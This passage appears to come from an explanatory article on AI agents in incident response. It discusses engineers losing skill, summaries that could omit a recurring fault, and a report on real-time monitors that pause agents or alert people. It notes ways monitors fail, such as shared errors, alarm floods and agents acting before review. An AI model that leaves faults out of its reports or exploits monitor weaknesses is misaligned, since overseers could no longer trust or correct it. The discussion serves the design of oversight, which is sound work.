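Palcuie also worries that, over the long term, engineers will learn little if Claude finds the fault and proposes the repair and they merely approve it. Junior engineers would lose the easy incidents they now practise on and could be unprepared for a hard one that the model can't solve. He offers no measurements, but this is the problem Bainbridge described 43 years earlier, applied to diagnosis by a language model.

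Models might still help people detect slow loops. At Anthropic, Claude summarises the 200 to 400 messages that engineers may write during a shift, so that the next team can catch up. A summary could show that the same minor fault has returned three days in a row, but Claude might also leave the fault out each time because it seemed unimportant.

### Stopping an agent while it works

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes automated monitors that follow an AI agent as it works. If a monitor detects something unusual, it either stops the agent or alerts a person. The report recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps. The checks across several steps are most likely to reveal a loop.

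How closely an agent needs monitoring would depend on how much damage it could do, how easily someone could reverse its actions, and how much freedom it has. An agent that only summarises logs would need less monitoring than one that can change critical systems. The latter would need strict monitoring even if each change seemed easy to reverse, because a backlog can remain after every setting is back to normal.

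According to the report, monitoring could cost about as much as running the agent, and a badly adjusted monitor could overwhelm people with alarms or miss serious failures. If the monitor is a language model, it may also make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if it reads the same data and the agent's explanation. Using a different model as the monitor would help only if its mistakes were different from the agent's.

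A monitor, however, has an easier task than the agent. The agent must work out why a service is failing, which is where Claude went wrong in Palcuie's examples. The monitor only has to check whether the service is healthier after each repair and whether the same fault keeps coming back. It could do this with a record of the agent's actions and a measure of customers' success that the agent can't change. It would still have to wait for each repair to take effect, or it would stop agents whose repairs were about to work.

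Someone also has to decide what the monitor should do when it detects a loop. If it only alerts a person, the agent may act several more times before anyone reads the message. If the agent restarts servers, the monitor could pause it before an engineer reviews the problem, because a short pause usually does little harm. But pausing a protective relay on a power grid could expose a generator to damaging voltage, so engineers would have to choose a safe response before the relay went into service.
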